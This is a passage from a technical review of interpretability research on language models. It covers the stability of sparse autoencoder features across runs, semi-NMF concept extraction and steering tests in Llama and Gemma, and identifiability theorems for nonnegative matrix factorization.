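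Stability made little difference to how well the SAEs' features could identify labelled concepts, a common measure of usefulness. All four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Agreement from a shared starting point

DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same random seed. Other researchers had matched features between adjacent layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

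The same problem affects archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a more stable alternative. These restrict each concept direction to the convex hull of the data. In practice, the method groups activations by k-means clustering, and each direction is a weighted average of the cluster centres plus a correction of limited length.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the reported stability came from how the runs were initialized. Each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, and all runs use the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training. The archetypal experiments varied the order of the data, whereas the earlier experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Song and colleagues kept that order fixed and varied the initial weights.

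The reply distinguishes runs that are stable, meaning they agree at the end of training, from runs that stabilize, meaning they start apart and move together. To test whether runs stabilize, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each direction to the nearest one in the other run. With shared centres, the distance stayed at about zero throughout. When they randomized the starting dictionary of the archetypal SAE, the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For an ordinary TopK SAE with a random start, it fell to about 0.17.

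They also took the method apart. The next table gives their results for the same layer, with distances after one-to-one pairing.

| SAE | Distance between final dictionaries | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared centres | 0.170 | 76% |
| Archetypal without the hull restriction, shared centres | 0.112 | 91% |
| Ordinary, shared centres | 0.112 | 91% |

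The last two rows match because removing the hull restriction turns the archetypal SAE into an ordinary SAE with the same initialization. The restriction therefore made the dictionaries less alike and the fit worse. The distances were in the same order for an image model.

There is also a geometric reason to doubt that restricting dictionary vectors to the hull could make the dictionary unique. Subtracting the mean from the activations places the origin inside the hull, so the hull contains a short vector in every direction that the data span. The restriction therefore limits the length of a concept's vector but does not rule out any of these directions.

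Cosines exaggerate agreement unless the mean is subtracted, because all the cluster centres share it as a component and so point in similar directions even when they otherwise differ. On Pythia, the average cosine between different centres was 0.362 before the subtraction and 0.002 after it. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

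The reply's evidence is also limited. It covers one layer of one small language model and images from a single class, with no search over training settings, so the restriction might help elsewhere. But the shared starting point is a flaw in the original comparison whatever further tests show.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose an explanation for why runs agree on some features and not others. They assume that each text's activation is an exact sum of at most K of M "atomic" concepts, with nonnegative weights. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property.

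A new theorem shows that the atomic dictionary is unique in a broad sense if every combination of K concepts occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. Any other dictionary that fits exactly and satisfies the same kind of inequality must use at least K concepts for some texts, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M columns. Earlier theorems compared only dictionaries with the same number of columns and the same sparsity. The new theorem still requires all the combinations, which no corpus can supply for large K, and it does not cover dictionaries with both more columns and more active concepts.

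Real SAEs may have far fewer columns than there are concepts. The paper's "recovery principle" covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain concept i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m most common. A dictionary with m columns recovers concept i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

provided that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Each concept must also appear without any given other concept in at least a fixed share of its texts. Larger dictionaries should then recover more and more of the common concepts, and retain those that smaller ones found.

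The constant C does not depend on the number of columns or concepts, but its value in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32. At that value, the guarantee applies only if concepts outside the m most common practically never occur. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weak and show simulations in which SAEs recover far more than it guarantees. The theorem therefore supports the general pattern but does not predict a particular percentage.

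They tested the pattern on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 columns on about 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

In the test across sizes, 72.6% of the directions in the Gemini SAEs with 4,096 columns had a match in every larger SAE, as did 69.4% in the Nemotron SAEs of that size. At 32,768 columns, the shares fell to 48.5% for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to have a match in every larger SAE, as the theory predicts.

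Repeating the Gemini training with a new seed gave a similar decline. The two runs shared 91.8% of directions at 512 columns, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Their figures are lower but compatible with these, because they required the encoder vectors to match as well as the directions.

To test agreement across data, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 columns on five different mixtures of texts. Pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while pairs of PCA dictionaries shared at most 15% and usually almost none. Changing only the seed can also make SAEs differ a lot, so some of the disagreement between these SAEs is probably not due to the data.

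These results are evidence against the view that SAE features are mostly accidents of training, at least for common features in these models. They are weaker evidence that the features are atomic, because two concepts that almost always occur together could share a direction in every SAE, and that direction would pass both tests.

### Broad and narrow concepts together

In their last test, Peng and colleagues checked whether large SAEs recover both levels of a hierarchy. They used words labelled by first letter, cities labelled by country and continent, and species labelled by biological group. For each category, they chose the feature and threshold that best identified it and measured their accuracy on held-out examples. For every level, average accuracy was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 columns.

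Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. In the Gemini SAE with 512 columns, one feature was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 columns, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab", which now had their own feature. With 131,072 columns, the "a" feature was active on 95% of words beginning with "ab", and the separate "ab" feature was still present.

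A difference in objectives may explain why this seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that no optimal dictionary contains both members of a strict hierarchy. Dorrell's objective penalizes the sum of the codes, so one code for "dog plus labrador" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate codes. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so a second code adds no penalty until that limit is reached. The experiments fit this explanation. The smaller SAEs allowed 32 active features per text and the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 at every size, the temporary loss of broad features disappeared.

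The two theories also make different assumptions about the amounts of each concept. In feature absorption, the "labrador" direction takes over part of "dog", and the code for "dog" falls by a multiple of the amount of "labrador". Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies allows the narrow concept's amount to exceed the broad one's by any factor. Absorption is then impossible, because it would make the code for "dog" negative on some tokens. In the earlier example with three dogs, the labrador had equal amounts of both concepts, so absorption was possible.

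Their theorem also assumes that each broad concept has two narrow ones, exactly one of which is present whenever the broad concept is. Texts about labradors and texts about poodles then fill two planes that meet only along the "dog" direction, as in the baseball example.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem promises less than a unique factorization. It recovers when each concept is active, but leaves the narrow concept's direction open. For a token with amounts x of "dog" and y of "labrador", and directions a and b,

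xa + yb = (x + λy)a + y(b − λa)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides have the same concepts active on the same tokens, but the "labrador" direction and the amount of "dog" differ. Two SAEs could therefore agree on which texts mention labradors and still give different results when a researcher adds the "labrador" direction to the activations.

The hierarchies in the trained SAEs are also looser than the ones in Dorrell's proof. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features from the largest Gemini SAE, but a pair qualified if the broad feature was active on just over 70% of the texts where the narrow one was. Many of these pairs may have enough exceptions for an optimal dictionary to hold both features, even with a penalty on the codes. Peng and colleagues also did not test the residual streams of language models, though they name doing so as a natural next step.

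## Labelling and steering tests of factorized language models

Researchers who factorize language model activations with nonnegative codes usually judge the concepts by labelling or steering tests rather than by repeated training. In a labelling test, they describe a concept from the tokens with the largest codes and check whether the description fits other text. In a steering test, they add the concept's direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as expected from the label.

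### Early factorizations

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018. Their dictionary had entries of either sign and more columns than dimensions, and the codes were sparse and nonnegative, much as in later SAEs. Because every layer adds to the same running vector, they used one dictionary for all layers, which let them follow a concept through the network. One direction responded to the word "left" in every sense at the input, but by layer 4 it responded mainly to the verb, as in "left the country". Using only this direction's layer 4 code to identify the verb gave an F1 score (which accounts for both misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

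In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) applied plain NMF to text classifiers. They added a ReLU to the final block of RoBERTa to get a nonnegative layer, then trained the model to classify reviews. For beer reviews, they trained it only to predict whether the overall rating was good. Some of the 20 concepts NMF found still matched the passages that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate or taste, with an average F1 of 47%, compared with 41% for the best earlier method. The 47% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same marked reviews to choose the best concept for each aspect.

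They also ranked concepts in film reviews by how much the classifier's output varied when they perturbed the codes. Deleting concepts in this order changed the prediction faster than deleting them in random order. The classifier therefore depends on these directions, but a different dictionary that fits equally well would have its own ranking and might also pass this test.

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* uses semi-NMF to extract 20 concepts from a captioning model's activations for a single word. For "dog", one concept covered hot dogs, and others covered black dogs, puppies and dogs shown with cats. The paper measures how well the words linked to an image's strongest concept match the image. The score for "dog" was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. A cruder dictionary, made of the longest activation vectors in the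 data, scored 0.55 for "dog" but beat semi-NMF for "bus", by 0.67 to 0.63. The cruder dictionary was worse in that its concepts shared many more words with one another, which the image scores alone would hardly have revealed.

### Groups of neurons from 200 sentences

Shafran and colleagues carried out the most detailed tests, on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Their main dataset has 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by the language model GPT-4o-mini. They record the neurons' activations on every token and factorize each layer separately:

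1. Fill the dictionary W with random numbers from a normal distribution, and the codes H with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Hold H fixed and compute the best-fitting dictionary, W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable.
3. In each column of W, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. (For GPT-2, which has fewer neurons, keep 5%.)
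4. Hold W fixed and multiply each entry of H by the matching entry of √(([WᵀX]₊ + [WᵀW]₋H) / ([WᵀX]₋ + [WᵀW]₊H)). Here [·]₊ and [·]₋ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts, so the multiplier is never negative and neither are the codes.
5. Rescale each concept's codes to length one, adjust its direction to compensate, and repeat from step 2 until the process converges.

The third step limits each concept to a small group of neurons, about 143 of the 14,336 in a Llama layer. This limit is also the extra criterion that semi-NMF needs, because without one an exact fit with a signed dictionary is never unique.

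### The detection score

To label a concept, GPT-4o-mini read the passages where its codes were largest and described what they had in common. It then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine between the concept's direction and any token's activations. The concept's score is

S = log(average for the fitting sentences / average for the neutral sentences).

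More than three quarters of the concepts had positive scores, so their directions matched the fitting sentences better. With 100 concepts, Llama's average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, 0.81 corresponds to cosines a little over twice as high on the fitting sentences.

These scores were similar to or better than those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of SAEs with 100 columns trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison puts the SAEs at a disadvantage, because they normally learn from millions of tokens or more. With so little data, the researchers struggled to find settings that avoided both columns active almost everywhere and columns that were never active.

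The score evaluates only the direction. The fitted codes help to choose the label, but the test does not measure how accurately they give the amount of a concept in a token.

### The steering protocol

For the steering test, the researchers added a concept's direction to the residual stream, or subtracted it, while the models continued the phrase "I think that". They used seven strengths, set by how far each one shifted the model's output probabilities. They generated eight continuations for each strength in each direction, or 112 per concept.

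GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on both how strongly they expressed the concept and how fluent they were. A concept's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best steering strength and sign. This mean is low if either rating is low. On a sample of 50 examples, human ratings correlated at 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's.

Difference-in-means, one of the comparison methods, takes the difference between the average activations over 72 sentences that express a known concept and 72 that don't. Semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The paper presents this comparison as a graph, without exact scores for the other methods. Semi-NMF's average scores in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2, so a typical concept still steered weakly or made the text less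 fluent. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

For later layers, GPT-4o-mini labelled each direction from the output tokens that the direction most raises or lowers when applied directly to the vocabulary. The steering test therefore partly checks whether a direction has the effect its label was based on. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair. But the test can't distinguish a true concept from a blend, because a blended direction would get a label that describes the blend.

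### Different starts and sparsity levels

Shafran and colleagues also ran the algorithm on Llama from three kinds of starting point.

| Starting point | Detection, first layer | Detection, last layer | Steering, layer 23 | Average rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.99 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3,325 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 2,474 |
| k-means clusters | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1,484 |

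The differences are small compared with the spread between concepts, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to the choice of start. This is true of the average scores, but the researchers never matched concepts across starts, so we don't know whether each start produces the same ones. Three different dictionaries could all have clear labels and steer equally well, just as many SAE features with no counterpart in another run were easy to interpret.

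Peng and colleagues found that separate SAE runs agree more when the dictionary is small. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs of a 15-column SAE shared 93% of their directions on average. A semi-NMF with 100 concepts might be similarly repeatable, but these results may not carry over, because an SAE has to compute all its codes with one formula and semi-NMF does not. Testing this would require pairing the columns from several starts and comparing how well each run fits.

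To test sparsity, Shafran and colleagues kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the entries in each column, and judged 1% best overall. It was best for steering at all five layers tested, but for detection 10% scored slightly higher than 1% in four of the six layers. A group of 1,400 neurons (10%) can therefore fit a label about as well as a group of 143 (1%), so the labelling test does little to show which neurons belong to a concept.

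### The price of a small dictionary

With 100 to 400 concepts and thousands of neurons, the concept directions can be linearly independent, unlike those of a wide SAE. This brings semi-NMF closer to meeting the conditions of the uniqueness theorems that require r to equal the rank of X. But those theorems also assume an exact fit. Even 200 sentences contain several thousand tokens, so the rank of X is probably far above 400, and the factorization can only approximate X. At best, the theorems would apply to the fitted product WH.

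The sparsity rule adds to the error. In Llama, 100 concepts with 143 neurons each have, in total, about as many nonzero weights as the layer has neurons. If some concepts share neurons, other neurons must belong to no concept, and the factorization reconstructs their activations as zero. The theorems on sparse codes might still imply that such a dictionary is unique, with neurons taking the place of tokens, but they also require a good fit.

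Small dictionaries also give coarser concepts. Shafran and colleagues factorized the dictionary itself, reducing it from 400 concepts to 200, 100 and 50. On sentences about time, directions for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend". They checked a wider set of concepts by adding each direction to the activations and recording which output tokens it promoted. In Llama, the 50 tokens that a broad direction promoted most included 46% of the top tokens of its narrower directions, compared with 5% for random pairings. Broad and narrow directions both affect the output, so steering doesn't determine how many concepts a dictionary should have.

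Larger dictionaries take a lot of memory because semi-NMF stores a separate set of codes for every token. *DUNE* (2026) uses semi-NMF as a comparison method and had to limit it to 400,000 tokens to fit in a graphics processor's memory.

### From directions to regions

Some of the same researchers have since moved away from single directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the residual stream into regions, each with a centre μ and ten local directions, which are the columns of a matrix L. An activation in a region is

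x = μ + Lz + noise,

where the local amounts z follow a normal distribution and can be negative. They fitted this model, a mixture of factor analyzers, to 100 million activations at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using between 1,000 and 32,000 regions.

The local directions are not unique, because the fit depends on L only through LLᵀ, and any rotation Q gives (LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LLᵀ. The data can determine only the space that the ten directions span, so the paper interprets that space as a whole. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports something similar for SAEs, whose unstable directions tend to lie in low-dimensional spaces that recur between runs.

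A concept can also cover several regions. The researchers used a language model to check whether 670 regions shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. It matched 61% of the regions with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three. Regions for happiness and surprise, for example, lay close together in a wider area about emotions. An ordinary dictionary might represent emotions with several directions, and nothing in the dictionary would connect them.

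Steering with a region moves the activation part of the way towards the region's centre, μ, from x to (1−α)x + αμ. Compared with earlier unsupervised methods, this roughly doubled the median steering score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked even better.

A separate benchmark tests whether a method can isolate one piece of information and change the model's answer by intervening on it. For the continent, country or language associated with an entity, using the centres alone in Gemma worked about as well as using the centres and local directions together. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the local directions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. So some information seems to depend on where an activation lies, and some on how it varies within a region.

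The regions may not be unique either. The average distance between centres was 72 when training started from random numbers, 108 from k-means clusters and 144 from randomly chosen activations. Some of these runs also fitted worse, so failed training could explain the differences. Still, a different division into regions would give different local spaces.

### What successful steering leaves open

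If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model write about baseball, the direction has a causal effect. This doesn't show that no other direction has the same effect, or that the factorization that produced the direction is unique.

In Llama, the MLP output matrix V maps 14,336 neuron activations to 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 independent combinations of neurons have no effect on the residual stream. Adding any of them to a concept direction changes the group of neurons but leaves the steered text probabilities exactly the same. The 1% sparsity rule, not the steering test, excludes most of these alternatives. Two groups of 143 neurons differ in at most 286 weights, and they can produce the same vector only if the corresponding columns of V are linearly dependent, which is unlikely in 4,096 dimensions.

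Blends are a harder problem because they do change the output. Let a and b be the directions for baseball and politics, and let a token contain amounts x and y of them. Without a further criterion, semi-NMF can replace the directions with

(a − 0.2b)/0.96 and (b − 0.2a)/0.96,

and the codes with x + 0.2y and y + 0.2x. The fit is exactly the same. Adding the first new direction promotes baseball and slightly suppresses politics. A judge who rates only baseball and fluency would probably give it much the same score as a. To notice the difference, the test would also have to measure the effect on politics.

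Hierarchies cause a similar ambiguity. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues amplified the neurons shared by the directions for all seven days of the week, which raised the model's score for each day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the other days' scores by between −1.7 and 0.6. The model could therefore have one concept for each day, or a general "day" concept plus a smaller one for each day, since both descriptions give directions that steer.

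Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors in general cannot be uniquely identified from their effects on the output. At low strength α, adding a vector v to the residual stream changes the output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have about the same effect. But J depends on the prompt, so v₀ would have to meet this condition for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath count the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts, about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama, rather than measuring J directly. With 200 prompts, the count could not exceed 199, and a direction in which the activations happen not to vary could still affect the output.

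Their experiments steer five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in versions of Llama and Qwen. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed classifiers' ratings of the text by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors found by a second method also gave similar ratings, although their cosines with the first method's vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The ratings could also be similar because neither vector changed the trait much.

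However, the outputs differed greatly. For formality in Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the next-token scores by 40.9, almost as much as the 43.7 from steering. The experiments therefore show that a trait rating can miss large differences between interventions, so it is a poor test of uniqueness, but they do not show that the vectors are equivalent.

A concept can be useful without being unique. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the algorithm of Shafran and colleagues to find the directions specific to a concept, then edits the MLP weights to erase that concept. If an edit removes the entire space that several directions span, it doesn't matter which directions are used to describe that space. A slightly blended direction may also be good enough for steering.

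Reading concepts from the codes requires a more accurate dictionary than steering does. In the baseball example, a token that contains one unit of politics and no baseball has a baseball code of 0.2 under the blended dictionary. The baseball direction could pass a steering test and still have the wrong code on every token about politics.

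## Guarantees that remain without full uniqueness

Partial identifiability means that some concepts, but not all, are unique, so they are the same in every factorization that fits the activations. This is enough for a researcher who only wants to know about baseball, as long as the baseball concept is one of the unique ones.

### One compound in a mixture

The idea comes from chemistry, where chemists following a reaction record the mixture's spectrum at successive times, then factorize the table into a spectrum and a concentration curve for each compound. Often many factorizations fit, but some of the curves or spectra are the same in all of them. Chemists had a rule for spotting these cases, but its justification was only informal. Gillis and Rajkó turned it into a theorem with a stricter condition.

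Suppose X = WH is an exact NMF and X has rank r. The direction of concept k is the same, up to scale, in every exact NMF with r concepts if two conditions hold:

1. Some token contains only concept k.
2. On the neurons where concept k has zero weight, the directions of the other r − 1 concepts are linearly independent.

Their first example has five neurons and three tokens:

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
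|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

One exact factorization uses the three tokens as the dictionary. The first concept, baseball, has zero weight on neurons 4 and 5, where the other two concepts have weights (2,1) and (2,2). These two vectors are linearly independent, so baseball's direction is unique.

To see why, suppose another dictionary of three directions also fits. Token 1 must then be a nonnegative combination of those directions. Token 1 is zero on neurons 4 and 5, so every direction that contributes to it must be zero there too. But the data have rank 2 on those neurons, so at least two of the three directions are nonzero there. That leaves only one direction that can contribute to token 1, and it must be baseball's.

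Without neuron 5, the theorem no longer applies. The directions (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,2) fit the data exactly, and token 1 becomes an equal mixture of the first two. Neuron 5 rules out this dictionary because the first direction would need a weight of −1/4 on that neuron. The chemists' rule required only one row like neuron 4, so it would have wrongly certified baseball. As in the hexagon example with four separate solutions, small adjustments to the original factorization would not reveal the alternative.

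Baseball's amounts may not be unique even when its direction is. With all five neurons, we can subtract the baseball direction from the other two directions, which leaves (0,2,0,2,1) and (0,0,2,2,2). The fit is still exact, but tokens 2 and 3 now contain one unit of baseball each instead of none. A second version of the theorem, with neurons and tokens exchanged, covers the amounts. It requires a neuron that is nonzero only in the baseball direction, and tokens without baseball whose codes for the other concepts span r − 1 dimensions. Adding a sixth neuron that is active only on token 1 would make baseball's amounts unique.

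Gillis and Rajkó also show how one certified concept can help certify others. If baseball's direction is known, any token that is zero on a neuron baseball uses cannot contain baseball. That leaves only r − 1 concepts to separate among those tokens, so condition 2 has to hold for r − 2 other directions instead of r − 1. The tokens must still vary in r − 1 dimensions. In an example with four concepts, one concept has zero weight on only two neurons, which is too few for the original theorem, but it can be certified once the first concept is known.

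Another of their theorems replaces condition 2 with a requirement for r − 1 linearly independent tokens that cannot share any ingredient with concept k's pure token. This means that, for each of these tokens, no nonnegative direction in the span of the data uses only neurons active in both that token and the pure token. The theorem can certify a concept that has zero weight on just one neuron.

They provide a program that applies these tests to a given factorization. On a mixture of five compounds from the chemistry literature, it certified three of the ten curves and spectra. They also used the successive projection algorithm to factorize a collection of 9,394 news documents with 1 to 100 topics, and every factorization passed the tests in full. That algorithm takes its concepts from the data, so condition 1 holds automatically and the result tests only condition 2. The certificates apply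 to the fitted product WH, not to the documents' actual word counts, which have a rank of at least 800.

### One concept in a language model

The concept of baseball can have a unique direction in an MLP layer with nonnegative activations only if some token contains baseball and no other concept, and the layer has at least r − 1 neurons that baseball never uses. The second condition seems much easier to meet. In the Llama dictionaries of Shafran and colleagues, each of 100 concepts uses about 143 neurons, which leaves more than 14,000 others. The first condition is harder to meet if a typical token contains dozens of concepts.

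Hierarchies rule out some of these guarantees but not all. Gillis and Rajkó apply the necessary condition that hierarchies violate to single concepts: a concept's codes can be unique only if the tokens that contain it do not include all the tokens of some other concept. "Dog" fails this test, but "labrador" can pass it. Take the earlier three tokens about dogs, with activations (1,0), (1,0) and, for the labrador, (1,1). Every exact NMF with two concepts has the directions

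(1,0) for "dog" and (s,1) for "labrador", with s between 0 and 1.

The labrador token always has one unit of "labrador", but its amount of "dog" is 1 − s. So the data determine the direction of the broad concept, "dog", and the codes of the narrow one, "labrador", but not the direction of "labrador" or the codes of "dog". A researcher could therefore rely on this factorization to identify which tokens are about labradors, but not to find a labrador direction for steering.

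The exchanged version of the theorem needs an anchor neuron instead of a pure token. If anchor neurons are as common as some of the 2026 studies suggest, the codes of narrow concepts may be the easiest part of a factorization to certify. Certifying them would still require nonnegative activations, which most current models do not have.

With a signed dictionary, the theorems fail completely. The proof relies on the fact that nonnegative directions cannot cancel on the neurons where baseball is zero, and signed directions can. In exact semi-NMF with two or more concepts and no further criterion, not even one direction is unique. Let s be the sum of all the directions and t the sum of all the rows of H. For any ε > 0, we can replace each direction wₖ and its row of codes hₖ with

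wₖ − εs/(1 + rε) and hₖ + εt.

The product is unchanged and the codes are still nonnegative, but every direction is different. A researcher could add a criterion such as minimum volume, but a guarantee for a single concept would then need a new proof.

The theorem also doesn't apply under superposition, where there are more concepts than neurons. Condition 2 requires at least r − 1 neurons that the concept does not use, and the concept must use at least one other, so r cannot exceed d. A much weaker guarantee holds for any number of concepts if the dictionary is nonnegative. If a token activates only one neuron, every exact dictionary must contain a direction along that neuron's axis, because nonnegative directions can add up to the token's activations only if each direction used lies along that axis. But a token in a real model normally activates many neurons in a layer.

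### The set of all factorizations

If a concept is not unique, we can still ask how much it varies across all exact factorizations. Chemists call these factorizations the set of feasible solutions, or the feasible set. When r equals the rank, we can describe the whole set from any one factorization WH. *Structural Modelling of Dynamic Networks and Identifying Maximum Likelihood* (2022) does this by finding every matrix Q that keeps both WQ and Q⁻¹H nonnegative.

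For the tokens (2,1) and (1,2), the feasible dictionaries have columns

(1,a) and (b,1), with a and b each between 0 and ½.

The first concept can therefore lie anywhere from (1,0) to (2,1). The cosine similarity between these extremes is 2/√5, or 0.894, well above the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. Two runs could therefore match on the first concept and still disagree about whether the token (2,1) contains the second. The token contains one unit of the second concept if the first is (1,0), but none if the first is (2,1).

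A cosine of 0.894 is closer to chance in two dimensions than in hundreds. Two random nonnegative directions in the plane have an average cosine of 0.81. In 768 dimensions, random directions of either sign have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so 0.894 would be far above chance. But one direction would still have a component perpendicular to the other, half as long as its component along it, and this perpendicular component could point in the direction of another concept.

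Some claims hold throughout the feasible set. In this example, the amount of the first concept in (2,1), divided by its amount in (1,2), is

(2 − b)/(1 − 2b).

This ratio is at least 2 for every allowed b, and it grows without bound as b approaches ½. So the first token contains at least twice as much of the first concept as the second token does, whichever factorization is correct. Claims about ranges or orderings can therefore hold for every allowed factorization even when the exact amounts differ between them.

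The set is much harder to compute when there are more concepts. According to Gillis and Rajkó, chemists have algorithms that map the whole set for up to four compounds, and a more recent method samples from the set when there are more. Restarting an ordinary algorithm does not generally produce the whole set.

Pan and Doshi-Velez describe the forms the set of solutions can take. If r equals the rank, any two dictionaries span the same subspace and differ by some Q. If r is larger, they may span different subspaces, even when each is the only solution within its own subspace. The stick-figure images are an example, because a perfect fit does not determine how the limbs share the torso. The possible shares for one torso pixel form a tetrahedron, which has three free parameters, so the 12 torso pixels give 36.

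However, every factorization in this family has the same codes and the same limb pixels, so the position of each limb doesn't vary. Pan and Doshi-Velez argue that moving the torso around gives every possible factorization, but their argument relies on Donoho and Stodden's theorem, whose published proof has a gap.

Ambiguity can also be confined to part of the data. Suppose one group of concepts is active only in certain neurons on certain tokens, and a second group only in other neurons on other tokens. A nonnegative concept that mixed the groups would put positive activations where the data have zeros. When r equals the rank, each group can therefore be factorized separately, and ambiguity in one does not affect the other. Concepts for French and for Python code might come close to this, but a single component present in both kinds of text would break the separation.

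### When the fit is only approximate

Real activations never fit a small factorization exactly. Gillis notes that a small enough change to a nonnegative matrix can raise the number of concepts an exact NMF needs, but cannot lower it. Noise therefore tends to rule out exact solutions with the original number of concepts, so the researcher has to look for factorizations that fit the data within some tolerance.

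If a concept's contribution to every token is smaller than the tolerance, we can set its codes to zero and point its direction anywhere. Pan and Doshi-Velez are therefore too optimistic about weak concepts when they expect the approximate dictionaries to lie in balls around the exact ones, with a radius equal to the tolerance.

Laurberg and colleagues prove that if an NMF is unique, then for any error we are willing to accept in W and H, there is some noise level below which the best-fitting NMF stays within that error. Because the true factorization is unique, every factorization that differs from it by more than the accepted error misses the noiseless data by at least some fixed amount. Noise smaller than half that amount cannot make any of them fit best. The theorem gives no formula for the noise level, so researchers cannot use it to judge whether a particular fit is good enough.

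They also tested two kinds of error on images made by adding pictures of a man, a dog and the sun. One was random noise. The other broke the additive model by making the pixels where the man and the dog overlapped too dark or too bright to be the sum of the two. Both errors had the same overall size. Random noise gradually blurred the recovered pictures. The overlap error had little effect until it reached a certain size, after which the algorithm's three pictures were the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself, with the sun no longer among them.

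The second kind of error is more worrying for language models. If two concepts together produce activations that are not the sum of their separate effects, a factorization may use a column for the combination. The average reconstruction error does not distinguish this kind of error from random noise.

For minimum volume, Barbarino and colleagues give a more explicit bound, which also allows a signed dictionary. The noise it permits is proportional to the dictionary's smallest singular value, which is small when the directions are close to linearly dependent. For moderately scattered codes (p² = r/2 in their condition), the permitted noise is also proportional to r^(−9/2), so going from 10 to 100 concepts lowers it by a factor of about 30,000, compared with about 32 for separable codes. A version of the successive projection algorithm that first transforms the data has a guarantee with no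 such dependence on r, but that guarantee applies only when the codes are separable or nearly so.

The paper does not establish whether these bounds are tight, and their constants are unspecified, so the true tolerance for noise may be much higher. But even with pure tokens, no guarantee can hold when the noise exceeds the smallest singular value, because such noise could make the directions linearly dependent. For two directions of length one and cosine c, this value is √(1 − c). The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had typical errors of about 0.4. With errors of that size on every token, a factorization would have no guarantee if any two of its directions had a cosine above 0.84.

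The bound also assumes that each token's codes sum to one. The version that suits activations instead makes each concept's codes sum to one across all tokens. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* reports that this constraint often destroys identifiability when some concepts are much more common than others, as they are in language. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos's theorem for exact factorization rules this out when the codes are sufficiently scattered, so the problem can arise only when the fit is approximate or the codes are less scattered. With noise, researchers usually minimize the fitting error plus a multiple of the volume. A large multiple can shrink the dictionary until some of the data lie outside it, so the concepts also depend on the multiple chosen.

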